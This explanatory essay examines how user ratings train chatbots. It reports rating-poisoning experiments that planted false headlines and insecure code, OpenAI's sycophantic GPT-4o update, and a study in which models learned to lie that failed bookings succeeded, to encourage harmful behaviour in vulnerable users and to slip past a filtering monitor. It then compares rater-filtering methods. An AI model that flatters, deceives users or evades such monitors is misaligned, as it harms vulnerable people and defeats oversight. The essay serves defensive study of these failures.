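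The experiments on false news show most clearly what honest ratings do and don't protect against. Hilel and colleagues wrote four false financial headlines, such as one reporting a one-day fall of 9 per cent in the S&P 500 share index. They varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary ratings and trained 240 models for each combination. Before this training, the model already preferred the false headline about a third of the time.

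| Ordinary ratings | No hostile ratings | 1,000 hostile ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

When Hilel and colleagues used five times as many ordinary ratings, the hostile share of the data fell from a third to an eleventh, but the false headline still won 73 per cent of the comparisons. They conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share.

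The weighted vote, $U/(U+D)$, helps explain why. Its totals include only ratings of the same answer or very similar ones, so ratings of pasta recipes add nothing to either total for a question about share prices. Roughly the same reasoning applies to the direct tuning that Hilel and colleagues used. Training used each rating once, so ordinary ratings made training longer without counteracting the hostile ones.

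This also limits what the experiment can show. The ordinary ratings were about unrelated subjects, so no honest user ever marked the false headline down. On a popular question many would. Suppose the employee of the home-care agency submits 200 thumbs-up for the false claim that Medicare pays for long-term residential care. If 5,000 other people have rated that claim and 80 per cent of them marked it down, the hostile ratings raise its estimated approval only from 0.20 to

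$$\frac{1000+200}{5000+200}\approx 0.23.$$

Suppose the 200 ratings instead favour a false claim about a small local competitor. Only 20 other people have rated the claim, all negatively, so the estimate rises from 0 to $200/220$, or 0.91. Obscure people, firms and places are more exposed than subjects many people ask about, because they have fewer honest ratings to offset the false ones.

Hilel and colleagues also used ratings to make the model write insecure code that skipped the check that a website is genuine. The model preferred the insecure version in at most 3 per cent of tests before training and in 53 per cent afterwards. They write that a few hundred hostile ratings are enough for this kind of change, but the 53 per cent came from a training set in which 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. A developer would probably notice a campaign that supplied so much of its data.

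The original study used only KTO, which left open whether the effects depended on that training method. In the ICLR version, Hilel and colleagues report that the effects persist under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested the first step of the attack on a commercial model, GPT-5, which produced the planted sentence in 43 per cent of attempts. But they could not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, and they did not attack a live product. All the training in the original study used a single small model, with two invented entities, four headlines and one flaw in code. They acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would stop the attack.

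### How honest ratings made ChatGPT a flatterer

The updated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency to please people rather than be candid sycophancy. OpenAI mentions no trolls or attackers in its account of the update.

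The update added users' ratings as a reward signal, along with fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

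A small example shows how this can happen with perfectly honest raters. Suppose the woman asking about the care home has half made up her mind. A candid answer would mention what her father stands to lose, while a flattering one would tell her that her instincts are right. Say that OpenAI's other signals score the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $\lambda$ and the other signals share the remaining $1-\lambda$, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

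$$0.6(1-\lambda)+0.9\lambda \;>\; 0.8(1-\lambda)+0.5\lambda,$$

which is true whenever $\lambda$ exceeds one third. The scores are invented, but they illustrate why a series of harmless-looking changes can end badly. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 leaves the candid answer ahead. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the order, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their impressions were the only evidence against the update. OpenAI overruled them because of the positive signals from users, whose approval had also been part of the training. It later said that launching the update was the wrong decision.

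The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose the failure it had helped cause. A thumbs-up shows that someone enjoyed one answer at that moment, but it takes repeated use, and often a written complaint, to show that a chatbot agrees with everything.

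How much of the sycophancy came from ratings is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without them, as Meta did with Love reactions, but it has published no such comparison.

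OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for stopping a launch, and add tests for sycophancy, but it did not say it would screen the people who give ratings.

### Finding the users who can be fooled

Flattery reaches every user, so someone is likely to complain. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a harm that most users would never see. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

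In one setting, the chatbot had to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling them the booking had gone through. In another setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When they rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

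Realistically, not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy chatbot's users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave sensible ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions gave no sign that anyone was gullible.

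The sensible majority fails to protect the minority here for a reason that a little algebra makes plain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the vulnerable share of users. Suppose a harmful answer raises the average rating from vulnerable users by $g$ and lowers the average rating from everyone else by $h$. If the model has to give everybody the same answer, training favours the harmful one only when

$$\varepsilon g > (1-\varepsilon)h.$$

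At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the gain $g$ would have to be more than 49 times the loss $h$. But if the conversation contains clues about who is vulnerable, the model can give the two groups different answers. The loss $h$ then drops out, and any gain from the vulnerable users is enough, provided the model sees sufficient numbers of them to learn from. Averaging over millions of raters protects well only while the model can't tell them apart, and chatbot users reveal a lot about themselves.

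Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from annotators is safer in this respect. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

They also tried to prevent the harm by filtering conversations rather than raters. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the filter let that through.

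Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made a harmful model look safer. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests. A developer is more likely to find harmful behaviour by reading conversations of the kind the model was trained on.

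The study's obvious weakness is that no real person took part. The experimenters decided how vulnerable users would rate and made the booking tool fail every time, and they concede that another setting, where users happened to enjoy the harmful things they tried, was unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, although the largest, with 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. The study therefore can't show how often this happens in real products, but it does show that a model can learn to single out a small group if that group rewards harmful answers. A few real users would plausibly reward a chatbot for endorsing a bad habit.

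### Which failures could filtering raters have prevented?

Filtering raters works best when a few people cause the harm and the developer can recognise them, as with the hobby chatbot's one abusive teacher and the planted facts. In the experiment with the invented animal, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile. If those 200 had come from one account, and the other 1,800 from people who rated once each, giving every person the same total weight would have cut the attacker's share from 10 per cent to less than 0.06 per cent (one part in 1,801). Deleting the account would have removed it altogether. The conversations would also have made the attacker easy to spot, because they kept returning to one obscure subject and the user supplied the exact sentence that later got the thumbs-up. An attacker who spread the work over 200 accounts would be harder to catch, and theorists have shown that even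 one strategic rater can badly skew some methods of combining ratings.

Screening users would have done little to protect Tay, because its repeat command worked for anyone on the first try, including people with no history of abuse. Microsoft needed to remove the command or check the tweets before Tay posted them.

Filtering out unreliable raters could have made GPT-4o's flattery worse. The people who pressed thumbs-up were ordinary users who liked what they read. A common way to judge raters is by how often they agree with others. If most people enjoy flattery, this method would class those who object to it as unreliable. Removing them would have made the reward model's training data favor flattery even more. OpenAI would have done better to reduce the weight on all user ratings, test for sycophancy, or listen to its expert testers.

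The therapy chatbot is a harder case. Excluding the vulnerable 2 per cent from the training data would have removed the reward for manipulating them. But with real users, a developer would have to work out who is gullible or dependent, and would then be discarding feedback from the people with most reason to complain about how the chatbot treats them. The filter would also miss people who are usually level-headed but not in the month after a bereavement. Choosing different users would not have helped with the booking chatbot, because none of them could see that the booking had failed. The developer could have caught that lie by comparing what the chatbot told the user with the booking tool's record.

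## How do developers decide which raters to trust?

To filter users' ratings or weight them by trust, a developer has to estimate how reliable each user is. Developers choose what annotators see, so they can check them with gold labels, which are known correct answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this doesn't work with users, who write their own prompts and can't be made to rate the same thing twice. The developer therefore has to compare a user's ratings with something else, such as other people's judgments, a trained model's predictions, or the user's own record. Chatbot companies don't disclose how they screen users today, so most of the evidence comes from research papers, including two from Meta about a chatbot it opened to the public in 2022.

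### Agreement with other raters

The simplest test of a rater is how often they side with the majority. Its flaw is that when two careless people outvote a careful one, the careful one gets the black mark. A better method came from medicine, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody ever learns which of them was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The procedure works out the answers and the error rates together:

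1. Guess the right answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving more influence to the raters who now look accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the third step, let $\pi_t$ be how common the answer $t$ is overall, and let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ says $k$ when the truth is $t$. If rater $j$ said $y_{ij}$ about question $i$, the probability that $t$ is the right answer is

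$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Suppose three people judge the care-home answer, and "good" and "bad" are equally likely beforehand. One rater is right 90 per cent of the time and says it is good. The other two are right 60 per cent of the time and say it is bad. Multiplying the probabilities gives $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$ for "good" and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ for "bad", so the answer is good with probability 0.80, even though two of the three raters said it was bad. When the procedure next updates the raters' records, it credits the first with 0.8 of a correct judgment and the other two with 0.2 each.

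"Right" here means only that a judgment fits the pattern in everyone's judgments. The method assumes each question has one true answer, so an honest minority rater can get a low score however carefully they rate.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to preference tuning in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Annotators had compared pairs of answers and picked one or called a tie. Huang and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability, then gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the comparison gets a weight of about 0.51. If all five agree, it gets 0.88.

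On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this helped one small model, Llama-3-8B. Its win rate against an older version of GPT-4, judged automatically on difficult requests, rose from 43.7 per cent with ordinary training to 46.6 per cent. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent on the same test but improved slightly on another.

The annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so their scores reflected a lack of data more than proven carelessness. Most chatbot users would be in the same position if the method were used on the public. The method also raised the share of comparisons declared ties from 12 to 29 per cent. Huang and colleagues left ties out of training, so the model was not trained on much of what people disagreed about.

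A second dataset didn't record who had made each judgment, so Huang and colleagues used the judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity. Most scores still improved. It's hard to see how the method could have identified unreliable annotators from that, so some of its benefit probably comes from discounting contested comparisons.

### Agreement with a classifier

Dawid and Skene's approach works best when several people judge the same thing, which chatbot users rarely do. A developer can instead check ratings against a classifier, a model trained to predict the label an item should have. But a classifier trained on those same ratings may learn to reproduce the bad ones.

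The usual remedy is cross-validation. The developer divides the ratings into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and has it predict the ratings in the fifth. The developer repeats this until every rating has a prediction from a classifier that never trained on it, and can then remove or reverse the ratings that differ from the predictions. This catches an isolated bad rating, because the other ratings contradict it. It works much less well if many people submit the same bad rating, because some of their ratings will be in the training parts every time.

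A classifier also can't distinguish an unusual rating that is a mistake from one that catches a problem other raters missed. A thumbs-down looks more credible when the rater's other ratings have been sound.

### A person's past record

Facebook has used people's track records to decide how seriously to take them when they report news as false. *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, an August 2018 Washington Post story republished by the South China Morning Post, reported that Facebook had begun predicting users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, said some people reported a story as false because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. According to The Week's *Facebook is rating your trustworthiness*, Facebook had a third party verify such reports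 to find people who consistently made false ones.

Facebook didn't publish a formula, but a simple one shows how a record can become a score. If checkers have confirmed $c$ of a person's $n$ reports, let the person's trust be

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5. Someone with eight confirmed reports out of ten scores 0.75, and someone with one out of ten scores 0.17. Adding 1 to the confirmed reports and 2 to the total stops a single lucky report from earning a perfect score, which eases the problem Huang and colleagues had with people who had labelled very little.

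The only criterion Lyons would confirm was a person's history of reports. The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018) explains that Facebook kept the rest secret so that people couldn't game the system. A user whose reports counted for less would therefore have had little chance of finding out why. Some privacy experts found the secrecy worrying, according to Morris's *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (2018). Lyons also said that Facebook had no single reputation score for each user and that its trust measure was one of thousands of behavioural clues.

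Facebook had an outside check on whether a report was correct. A chatbot developer could check some ratings the same way, such as a thumbs-down on a claim about what Medicare covers. But a fact-checker can't settle how much weight a daughter should give her own career, so for ratings like that, a rater's record has to be based on agreement with other raters or with a model.

### Meta's helpers and trolls

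Meta's researchers combined a classifier with people's track records while preparing to learn from the users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for American adults in August 2022. Its developers, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), wrote in *BlenderBot 3* that they planned to retrain it in large batches on data from its conversations, and that this would need learning methods robust to adversarial behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*.

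Ju and colleagues built an artificial test, SafetyMix, so that they would know which labels were wrong. They took messages that crowdworkers had written, each with a known label of safe or unsafe, and divided them among imaginary users, about ten messages each. "Helpers" labelled their messages correctly. Ordinary "trolls" reversed 80 per cent of their labels. In each run, half the users were trolls. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 messages and measured its errors on 1,000 others with correct labels, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally. The task was to recognise unsafe messages, so it is only an analogy for judging which chatbot answers are good.

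One of their filters gives each label $x$ a score that depends partly on the label and partly on the person:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(\text{the same person's other labels}).$$

Here $f(x)$, the trust in a single label, is the probability that a cross-validated classifier gave to the label the person chose. The function $g$ is the average of $f$ over the person's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to each. The filter removes any label whose score is below a cutoff.

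The same formula could score thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it would protect an occasional odd judgment from someone with a good record. Suppose the formula gives equal weight ($\alpha=0.5$) to a rating's own trust and the average trust of the person's other ratings, and the filter removes ratings that score below 0.5. If a rating has a trust of 0.3 but the person's nine other ratings average 0.9, its score is $(0.3+0.9)/2=0.60$, and the filter keeps it. If five of those nine ratings were also at 0.3 and the other four at 0.9, their average would fall to 0.57 and the score to 0.43, so the filter would remove the rating.

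The rule also protects an occasional hostile rating. If a troll mixes three hostile ratings at 0.3 with seven harmless ones at 0.9, all three hostile ratings are kept, because each scores 0.53. Anyone who knows or guesses the rule can build trust with harmless ratings and use it to protect the ones they care about.

Ju and colleagues compared this mixed score with three simpler filters. The first removed individual labels that did not match the classifier's predictions. The second removed all labels from users whose labels differed from those predictions too often. The third removed all labels from the worst users, then the suspicious labels from everyone else. The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each method.

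| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Individual labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Whole users, then individual labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Mixed score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls' bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the best filter cut the error from 31 to 12 per cent. Knowing exactly which labels were bad would have cut it to 8 per cent, but not back to 4 per cent, because removing those labels left less data to learn from. Removing only whole users was too crude, since ordinary trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly.

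Only 54 per cent of the labels that the best filter removed were ones trolls had got wrong, so nearly half were sound. It caught 83 per cent of the roughly 80 bad labels in each set of 200, which implies that it removed about 120 labels altogether. This was worthwhile when half the users were trolls, but with no trolls the same filter raised the error from 4 to 5 per cent. A developer whose users are mostly honest therefore has much less to gain from filtering than the 31 per cent starting point suggests.

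The gaslight trolls were a bigger problem. They submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, for instance because they contained no swear words, and marked every one as safe. Every filter in the table made the final classifier worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to counter the trolls' labels. In this test the whole-user filter removed only bad labels but produced the highest error, 38 per cent, so catching trolls accurately doesn't guarantee a better model. Ju and colleagues think real trolls could well behave like the gaslight ones.

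### What happened with real users

Ju and colleagues also tried two of their methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Here no one knew who the trolls were, so three crowdworkers read each message and answered the question "Is the last message a good response?" If most said no, the message counted as troll-like.

That definition of a troll is so broad that someone who abruptly changed the subject could have counted as one. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of people's messages to be poor, but only 42 per cent of those were rude or inappropriate. The rest were off topic, nonsensical or bad in some other way.

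By this standard, the score that considered a person's other messages found trolls better than one that judged each message alone. But Ju and colleagues scored the messages with an existing safety classifier and used no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The result therefore shows that people who send one bad message tend to send more, but not that the method can find dishonest raters.

Meta tested the idea on actual ratings the following year. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3's users and removed the ratings of users who disagreed too often with a cross-validated model. They then trained reward models on different sets of ratings and checked how often each correctly classified an answer as good or bad.

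| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Switching to crowdworkers raised it by about 8, with a quarter as many ratings. But crowdworkers also supplied the test's correct answers, and the test used only cases where three of them agreed. A user who wanted different things from a chatbot than the crowdworkers did would have lowered the measured accuracy without being wrong.

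Xu and colleagues also looked at whether people who behave badly give bad ratings. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. When users liked an answer, crowdworkers agreed that it was good 92 per cent of the time in ordinary conversations and 81 per cent of the time in adversarial ones. When users complained that an answer was off topic, the two kinds of conversation hardly differed. Crowdworkers thought the answer was good in 39 per cent of the ordinary cases and 36 per cent of the adversarial ones.

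Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. People who swear at a chatbot can still notice when its replies no longer fit the conversation. A developer that excludes rude raters will lose honest ratings along with malicious ones.

### Newer ways to judge users who rate alone

The Meta filters checked the ratings once, before the final training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep checking while the chatbot trains. When a rater prefers one answer to another, let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot in training gives to that preference being right, and let $\eta$ be the rater's estimated reliability. The confidence in the rating is

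$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

Suppose the chatbot assigns a rater's preference only a 20 per cent chance of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, confidence in the preference is 0.69, so training mostly follows the rater. If the reliability is 0.6, confidence drops to 0.27, and training favours the answer that the rater rejected. The rater's reliability is then reset to the average confidence in all of their ratings, and the process repeats.

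The method improved win rates on an automated benchmark by up to 7 percentage points. Cao and colleagues also prove that it can recover each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes a chatbot whose predictions already match people's true preferences. If the chatbot misses some kind of error, as models often do, a user who keeps pointing it out will look unreliable.

Cai and Li avoid asking a model to judge each rating. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from models of different strength and watching how often the user picks the stronger one. If a fully attentive person would do so with probability $\mu$, a person with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 does so with probability

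$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

If an attentive user picks the stronger model with probability $\mu=0.74$, they would choose it about 37 times in 50, while someone clicking at random would choose it about 25 times. The developer doesn't need to know what the conversations were about, but it needs a fair number of choices from each user and has to keep showing people answers from a weaker model.

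Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each and removed the 20 per cent who looked least attentive. The trained model's win rate over its untrained version rose from 60 per cent without the filter to 64 per cent with it. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference. The method would treat a person who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter or plainer answers as careless. The simulation included no such users, because a reward model made the attentive choices and the inattentive ones were coin flips.

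### Turning a rater's judgments around

A troll who reliably prefers the worse answer is useful to a developer that knows it, because the developer can do the opposite of what the troll says. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative. If a reward model scores two options $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the probability that rater $k$ prefers $A$ is

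$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(A)-R(B)]\big).$$

Suppose $A$ scores one point higher than $B$. A rater with a trust of 1 should prefer $A$ 73 per cent of the time, and a rater with a trust of 0 should prefer it half the time. A rater with a trust of −1 should prefer $A$ 27 per cent of the time, so training treats that rater's vote for $B$ as evidence for $A$. The method learns the trust values and the reward model together, and raters don't all have to judge the same things.

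Hosseini and colleagues tested this in simulated robot control with four simulated raters, one of whom gave reversed preferences. When the task was to sweep an object into a target, their robot succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. The best competing method succeeded about half as often, and counting all raters equally almost never worked. A rater who reversed preferences only some of the time ended up with trust near or slightly above zero, so an inconsistent troll can avoid having their preferences inverted.

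If every trust value and every reward in the equation changes sign, the predicted ratings stay the same, so the method can't tell from the ratings alone which camp is honest. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model with no preferences, which lets the larger camp determine which of the two solutions the method reaches. In separate tests with known right answers, the method reached the correct result in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it was wrong in all 200, and it typically trusted the adversaries and inverted the honest rater's ratings.

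Hosseini and colleagues warn that inversion makes sense only if everyone shares the same underlying goal, and that it could override the valid preferences of people with minority views. For example, a man who believes that children owe their parents care at home might give a thumbs-down every time a chatbot advises otherwise. A filter would ignore his ratings, but with a negative trust value, each thumbs-down would make the chatbot more likely to give the advice he objects to.

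## Can a filter tell a hostile group from a minority?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college, and has to decide whether its answers should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. It asks 1,000 users how much better an answer would be without the grant. Nine hundred would slightly rather not read about it and score the omission +0.1. The other hundred badly want the information and score the omission −2. The average score for leaving the grant out is

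$$\frac{900(0.1)+100(-2)}{1000}=-0.11,$$

so the chatbot should mention it. If the company first discards the hundred as outliers, the average becomes +0.1 and the chatbot should leave the grant out. The numbers are invented, but the scenario comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

The hundred accounts may belong to poor applicants who need to know how to afford college, in which case discarding their ratings is a serious mistake. Or they may all belong to one person who works for a firm that charges families to fill in aid forms, in which case the company should discard the ratings. The ratings are identical either way, so a filter that uses only ratings must treat both groups alike, and it will be wrong about one of them.

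A more sophisticated filter has the same problem. Dawid and Skene's error rates and Meta's cross-validated classifiers are calculated from the ratings, so identical ratings produce identical results. Making the decision random doesn't help either. A filter that keeps the hundred with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ if they are honest and $1-p$ if they are hostile, so it can't do better than even odds in both cases.

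The argument applies fully only when a hostile group rates exactly as an honest minority would, and real attackers are often easier to spot. In the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, the simulated attacker kept returning to one invented animal. But an attacker who knows about the filter has a strong reason to imitate a minority's ratings.

Raters may also disagree for innocent reasons other than holding a minority view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no settled preference to report, a possibility that most methods for handling disagreement ignore. Even carelessness is hard to rule out when there are few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each labelled by three annotators, and acknowledges that when the annotators split two to one, the one who disagreed may have misread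 the post.

The company can still choose sensibly between the two possible mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the hundred are hostile. Leaving the grant out benefits the 900 by 90 points in total, and it costs the hundred 200 points if they are real applicants. The expected benefit is

$$90-200(1-q),$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.55. The company should therefore discard the ratings only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not, with a little to spare. But this takes the scores of −2 at face value. If the company treats any score below −1 as −1, the threshold drops from 55 to 10 per cent. The decision depends on how likely an attack is and how much the hundred really care, and the company can't learn either from the scores alone.

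### Why clicks are worse than scores

Most developers have less information than the college chatbot's owner, because a click doesn't record how strongly someone feels. If everyone picked the answer they preferred, 900 people would vote to leave the grant out and 100 to mention it. The result would be the same whether those 100 stood to lose a college place or were only mildly curious.

People are not that consistent, and their inconsistency reveals a little about how much they care. Preference-tuning methods usually assume that someone who scores an omission $s$ chooses it with probability $\sigma(s)$. Someone at +0.1 would then choose it 52 per cent of the time, and someone at −2 only 12 per cent. But very different groups of people can still produce the same clicks:

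| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score given by 900 people | +0.1 | −0.29 |
| Score given by 100 people | −2 | +6 |
| Average score for leaving the grant out | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Share of choices that leave it out | 48.4% | 48.4% |

To get the highest average score, the chatbot should mention the grant to Group A but not to Group B. A developer who sees only anonymous choices can't tell which group made them, even with unlimited data.

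Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this problem is general. If there are at least two possible answers and two types of user, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the higher average score. One of their proofs dilutes the population with people who don't care. If nine-tenths of any population is replaced with such people, and everyone who remains cares ten times as much, each answer's average score stays the same but nine-tenths of the choices become coin tosses. With enough dilution, the data look like pure chance whichever answer is better, so no fixed amount of data is enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version for people who always choose the answer they prefer.

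Even if every rater is honest, anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to weigh a minority's strong preference against a majority's weak one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing facts, such as a student's family income, "hidden context."

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on comparisons, which can't reveal an answer's average score, instead ranks answers by the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90 per cent of users slightly prefer an answer that the other 10 per cent find offensive. The offensive answer has a lower average score, −0.1 compared with 0.5 for the alternative, but standard training ranks it higher.

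The average may not be the right target either. Shirali and colleagues defend it as the natural choice for a single shared model, but they call this a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that raters can gain by misreporting what they want. If strong preferences count for more, the aid-form firm has a reason to exaggerate its own.

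A developer can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out of the training data which criterion each rater had used. On the mixed data, one version of the method attributed 53 per cent of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, compared with 89 per cent on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data. The drop showed that something unrecorded was affecting the ratings.

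They then judged each answer by the bottom end of its estimated range, so an answer some raters would strongly dislike scored badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version reduced this to 13 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the college chatbot, the same caution would protect poor applicants who strongly object to losing information about the grant, but it would equally protect anyone who pretended to object.

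### A limit that more data can't remove

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device, or worker, sends suggested updates to a central server, which combines them. Researchers call faulty or malicious workers Byzantine. The usual defence is to discount updates that differ from the rest. This works well if all the honest workers have similar data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, studied what happens when honest workers' data differ.

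The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In the college chatbot's case, suppose 900 raters want no sentences about financial aid in an answer and 100 want ten. The company wants the mean of what honest raters asked for, because that number has the smallest average squared distance from their requests. The mean is one if everyone is honest and zero if the hundred are attackers. Because the ratings are identical, any rule must give the same number in both cases. The safest compromise is half a sentence, which is wrong by half a sentence in either case.

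More generally, let $\delta$ be the share of participants who may be hostile, and let $\zeta^2$ be an upper limit on how much the honest ones differ, measured as a variance. In this construction, no rule can guarantee an expected squared error below

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

In the example, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta^2=10$, a little above the actual variance of 9, so the floor on the squared error is 0.25, which corresponds to an error of half a sentence. The floor is zero if there are no attackers or if all honest raters want the same thing. When there may be attackers and honest raters differ, some error is unavoidable, and it grows with the possible share of attackers and with how much honest raters differ. Collecting more ratings from the same people or training for longer doesn't reduce it.

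Karimireddy and colleagues also measured what such defences do when nobody is attacking. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others and different workers holding different digits. Simply averaging the workers' updates gave about 99 per cent accuracy. Three standard defences gave between 80 and 90 per cent, because the models trained with them learned only the two or three most common digits. A fourth method, which limits how far any update can move the average instead of looking for a typical update, was as accurate as simple averaging.

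They then designed an attack in which every malicious worker copies the same honest one. The server can't identify the copies, because each is exactly what an honest worker might have sent. With five attackers among 25 workers, the three defences scored between 37 and 79 per cent, while simple averaging scored 93 per cent. An attacker can therefore create the ambiguity deliberately by imitating a real minority. In the college chatbot example, the aid-form firm would only need to copy one low-income student's ratings.

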